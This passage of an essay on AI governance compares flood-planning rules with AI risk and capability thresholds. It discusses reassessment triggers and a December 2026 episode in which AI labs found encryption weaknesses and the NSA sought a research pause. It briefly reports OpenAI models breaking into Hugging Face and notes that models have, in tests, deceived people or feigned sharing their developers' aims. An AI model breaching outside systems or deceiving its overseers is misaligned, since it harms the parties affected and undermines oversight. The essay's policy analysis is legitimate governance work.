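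A planner therefore can't deal with the unimagined by adding a few more states or widening the probabilities, but may still suspect that the list of states is incomplete without knowing what is missing. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini built on David Kreps's work about choices between *menus*, sets of options from which a person will choose later. Suppose a council could settle on either the higher dike or the barrier today, but would pay to keep both available. It must think it might come to want either one, even if it can't explain why. The paper showed that an observer with a full enough record of such choices can work out a single list of the ways the council's preferences might turn out.

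This gives a theoretical basis for the flood planners' habit of reserving land, since an option can be worth paying for even when nobody can name the event that would make it useful. The theory is limited, though, because the council behaves as if it had weighed every way it might come to value its options, and it can keep open only the options it knows about.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that, under strong assumptions, people who cannot describe future events in advance need not be worse off for it, as long as they can foresee the possible gains and losses. A drafter might therefore base the rule on results rather than causes.

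### Rules for events that nobody listed

Dutch flood law comes close to doing this. In 2017 the Netherlands stopped setting standards for how often a critical water level may occur and instead limited the yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of dike. Engineers can apply such a limit whether the threat comes from the sea, the river or sinking land. If the town's ordinance required action whenever the yearly chance of flooding exceeded a set figure, it would cover both the river and the muskrats. But engineers who had never thought of muskrats would leave them out of the estimate and report that the dike was safe. When a trigger is defined by a failed objective, the list of causes is in the engineers' calculations instead of the law, so they can correct it without a vote.

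Adaptive policymaking adds a *reassessment trigger*, which reopens the whole plan when its assumptions no longer hold. OpenAI's framework has a loose version, under which the company reviews the dangers it tracks, either periodically or "when we learn significant new information". Kolt and colleagues looked at four prominent AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All four could change, but none specified what information would prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, because rules written to cover every contingency are bound to fall short. They see a place for open-ended standards instead.

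That is a fair point, but the old rule normally stays in force while people reassess it. A deadline for the reassessment helps, as does an interim measure that applies until it is finished. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes reviewing the rules every three or six months, with a compulsory examination of incidents and near misses. Six months is a long time on METR's trend, because an indicator that doubles every 131 days grows 2.6-fold in that time.

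Xavier would also let patterns of incidents automatically trigger tighter access, independent review or suspension. The proposal synthesizes other work, and nobody has tested it. A great advantage of incident triggers is that no one has to predict the cause. OpenAI tightened its controls after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, but later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

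The aviation industry can learn from accidents because each one is limited to a few aircraft. The first serious AI incident might not be so limited. Kolt and colleagues warn that many products rely on the same model, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at once. They also compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when the evidence is poorest, and may achieve little once everyone is sure.

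A *general duty*, such as the duty to assess and reduce serious risks under the EU's AI Act, is broader than any trigger. But the Act defines systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and Kolt and colleagues object that this largely ignores the unpredictable ways in which failures spread. A general duty also leaves the developer to work out what to do and when, and the regulator may not disagree until after the harm is done.

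### Does AI have a flood standard?

A flood standard works because engineers can use a long series of gauge readings to estimate how often the water will reach a given height. The closest equivalent for AI would be a *risk threshold*, a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare it with the more usual capability threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

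Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people care about risk itself. Unlike capability thresholds, risk thresholds also reflect precautions outside AI, such as the controls on made-to-order DNA that Karnofsky mentioned.

The estimate is hard to make because it requires judging how many people might attempt an attack, how many of them would use the model, and how much it would improve their chances. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. An engineer with an error that large could not tell a once-in-1,250-years flood from one that comes every 46 years. There is also no long record of AI catastrophes to check the estimate against.

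Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Using the two kinds of threshold this way is probably the best approach available at present. It keeps the objective in writing, so a company can check its capability thresholds against it when circumstances change. But the thresholds that trigger action still depend on a list of known dangers, and in 2026 AI companies encountered a danger that wasn't clearly on that list.

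### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet. They said they found the flaws while testing unreleased models, and that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026).

Neither company's researchers had broken the encryption. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The NSA is the US agency that breaks codes and protects the government's own. In private talks that began in the summer, at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre about their unexpectedly fast progress.

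No threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework clearly covers such a discovery. The framework's cybersecurity definitions mention vulnerabilities, zero-day exploits and attacks on hardened targets, but not cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. A mathematical weakness might count as an "operationally relevant" vulnerability, which would put a model at the High level if it could also exploit the weakness automatically. The discovery fits less easily under Critical, which requires working exploits or a complete attack.

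Even a generous reading would have changed little. OpenAI had already classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September. Critical is the framework's highest level, so a new danger in the same category had no further threshold to cross. The framework's general definition of severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would easily cover the collapse of widely used encryption, but its triggers were too narrow.

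The event could have been imagined in advance. On 28 July Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. A company with a working reassessment trigger could have responded by writing a threshold for cryptanalysis. OpenAI's framework makes that awkward, because under it the company fully tracks a danger only if it can measure the relevant ability. Until then, the company can list the danger as a subject for research, which has weaker consequences.

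The joint statement does not refer to any threshold or safety framework. People made the main decisions as they went along:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To report the weaknesses | The companies, which informed the US government |
| To pause research on cryptography | The NSA asked, and the companies reportedly agreed |
| What to publish, and when | The companies, in close consultation with the government |
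| To speed up the change to new encryption | The NSA urged it for the most sensitive government networks; the companies brought forward their own |

The pause is the least certain entry. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. A Reuters report the next day, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two anonymous sources who said all three had complied. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source dated Anthropic's pause to October. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and it endorses the argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

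The government could point to one written promise, the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies had signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). When the weaknesses became public, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies that they had committed to act responsibly (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The Accord is a kind of general duty without legal force.

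The most helpful measure was one that governments had prepared for a different reason. Cryptographers had developed new encryption standards because they expected quantum computers to break the old ones. The new standards rest on different mathematics, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found do not affect them. In June, months before the public warnings, the president had signed an order to speed up the transition, according to the joint statement of 2 December by the NSA and two other US offices. Someone who had prepared only for quantum computers would still have had the right replacement ready, just as a higher dike protects against flooding whether the sea rises or the land sinks.

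Luck played some part in this. On 30 November Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, though Caputo and colleagues report that independent cryptographers judged it impractical. If the attack had been practical, the replacement would have failed along with the original.

Lead time is still a problem even though the new standards are available. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish changing their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. But an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption can be broken. A message that must stay secret for ten years therefore needs the new encryption ten years before the old kind fails, and the trigger must allow for both those ten years and the time the change takes.

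The improvised response was fast, and VandeHei praises it as "smart, proactive thinking". The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government was right to take charge of code-breaking research. The NSA has expertise that no company policy could supply, and it would be unwise to publish every detail of a weakness to justify a pause. These are good reasons to leave room for judgement.

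They are weaker reasons for having no public rule about who exercises it. VandeHei writes that the agency occasionally slows unreleased models in something "like a secret regulatory regime", and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders do not know what evidence starts or ends such a pause. The NSA is also a code-breaking agency, so it may want to use a weakness that others would want fixed. The government could publish who decides, how soon someone must review the decision and how a company can contest it, without naming any algorithm.

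The NSA is now considering rules of its own. The Jerusalem Post reports that they could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the government adopts them, the next discovery of this kind will trigger rules that were written only after this one.

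### Do people get used to what once alarmed them?

Writing a rule only after an event has another drawback besides delay. People who have watched AI models improve a little every few months may no longer be alarmed by something that would have shocked them a few years earlier. Some people concerned about AI risk therefore argue for *retroactive if-then commitments*, in which developers ask what they would have promised in, say, 2020, and behave as if they had promised it.

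Someone writing in 2020 might have wanted development to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, at least in tests. On this argument, companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on the right precautions and the companies have put them in place. It doesn't matter much if a model only nearly did these things, because a developer should act when a system looks potentially dangerous rather than wait until it definitely is.

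The argument is right that setting limits early has an advantage, because a person who does so before the product exists has no sales to lose and has not had time to get used to the product. OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. Under its 2025 framework, the company was to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In September 2026 it released Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. Whether or not its new safeguards are adequate, the word "Critical" now sounds less alarming than it did.

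But nobody made these promises in 2020. Anyone who invents them today knows which thresholds the models have crossed and will almost inevitably choose those. Someone in 2020 could equally have proposed a pause once a machine could pass for a human in conversation, which most people would now consider a poor predictor of catastrophe. A pause that lasts until safety researchers agree might also never end.

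A threshold set in advance can turn out to be badly chosen. The Bank of England was right not to raise interest rates merely because unemployment had fallen below 7 per cent. It could point to low inflation as evidence that the threshold no longer meant what its drafters had thought. It is fair to ask for similar evidence from an AI developer that wants to drop a threshold. If the company has learned that an ability is less dangerous than it feared, or that a safeguard works, it can publish what it found. The case for keeping the threshold is much stronger if all that has changed is that several models now have the ability and nothing terrible has happened yet.

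This test is easier to apply if the drafters recorded what harm they expected when they set the threshold. Otherwise, people arguing about the threshold years later have to guess whether the danger has passed or they have just stopped noticing it.
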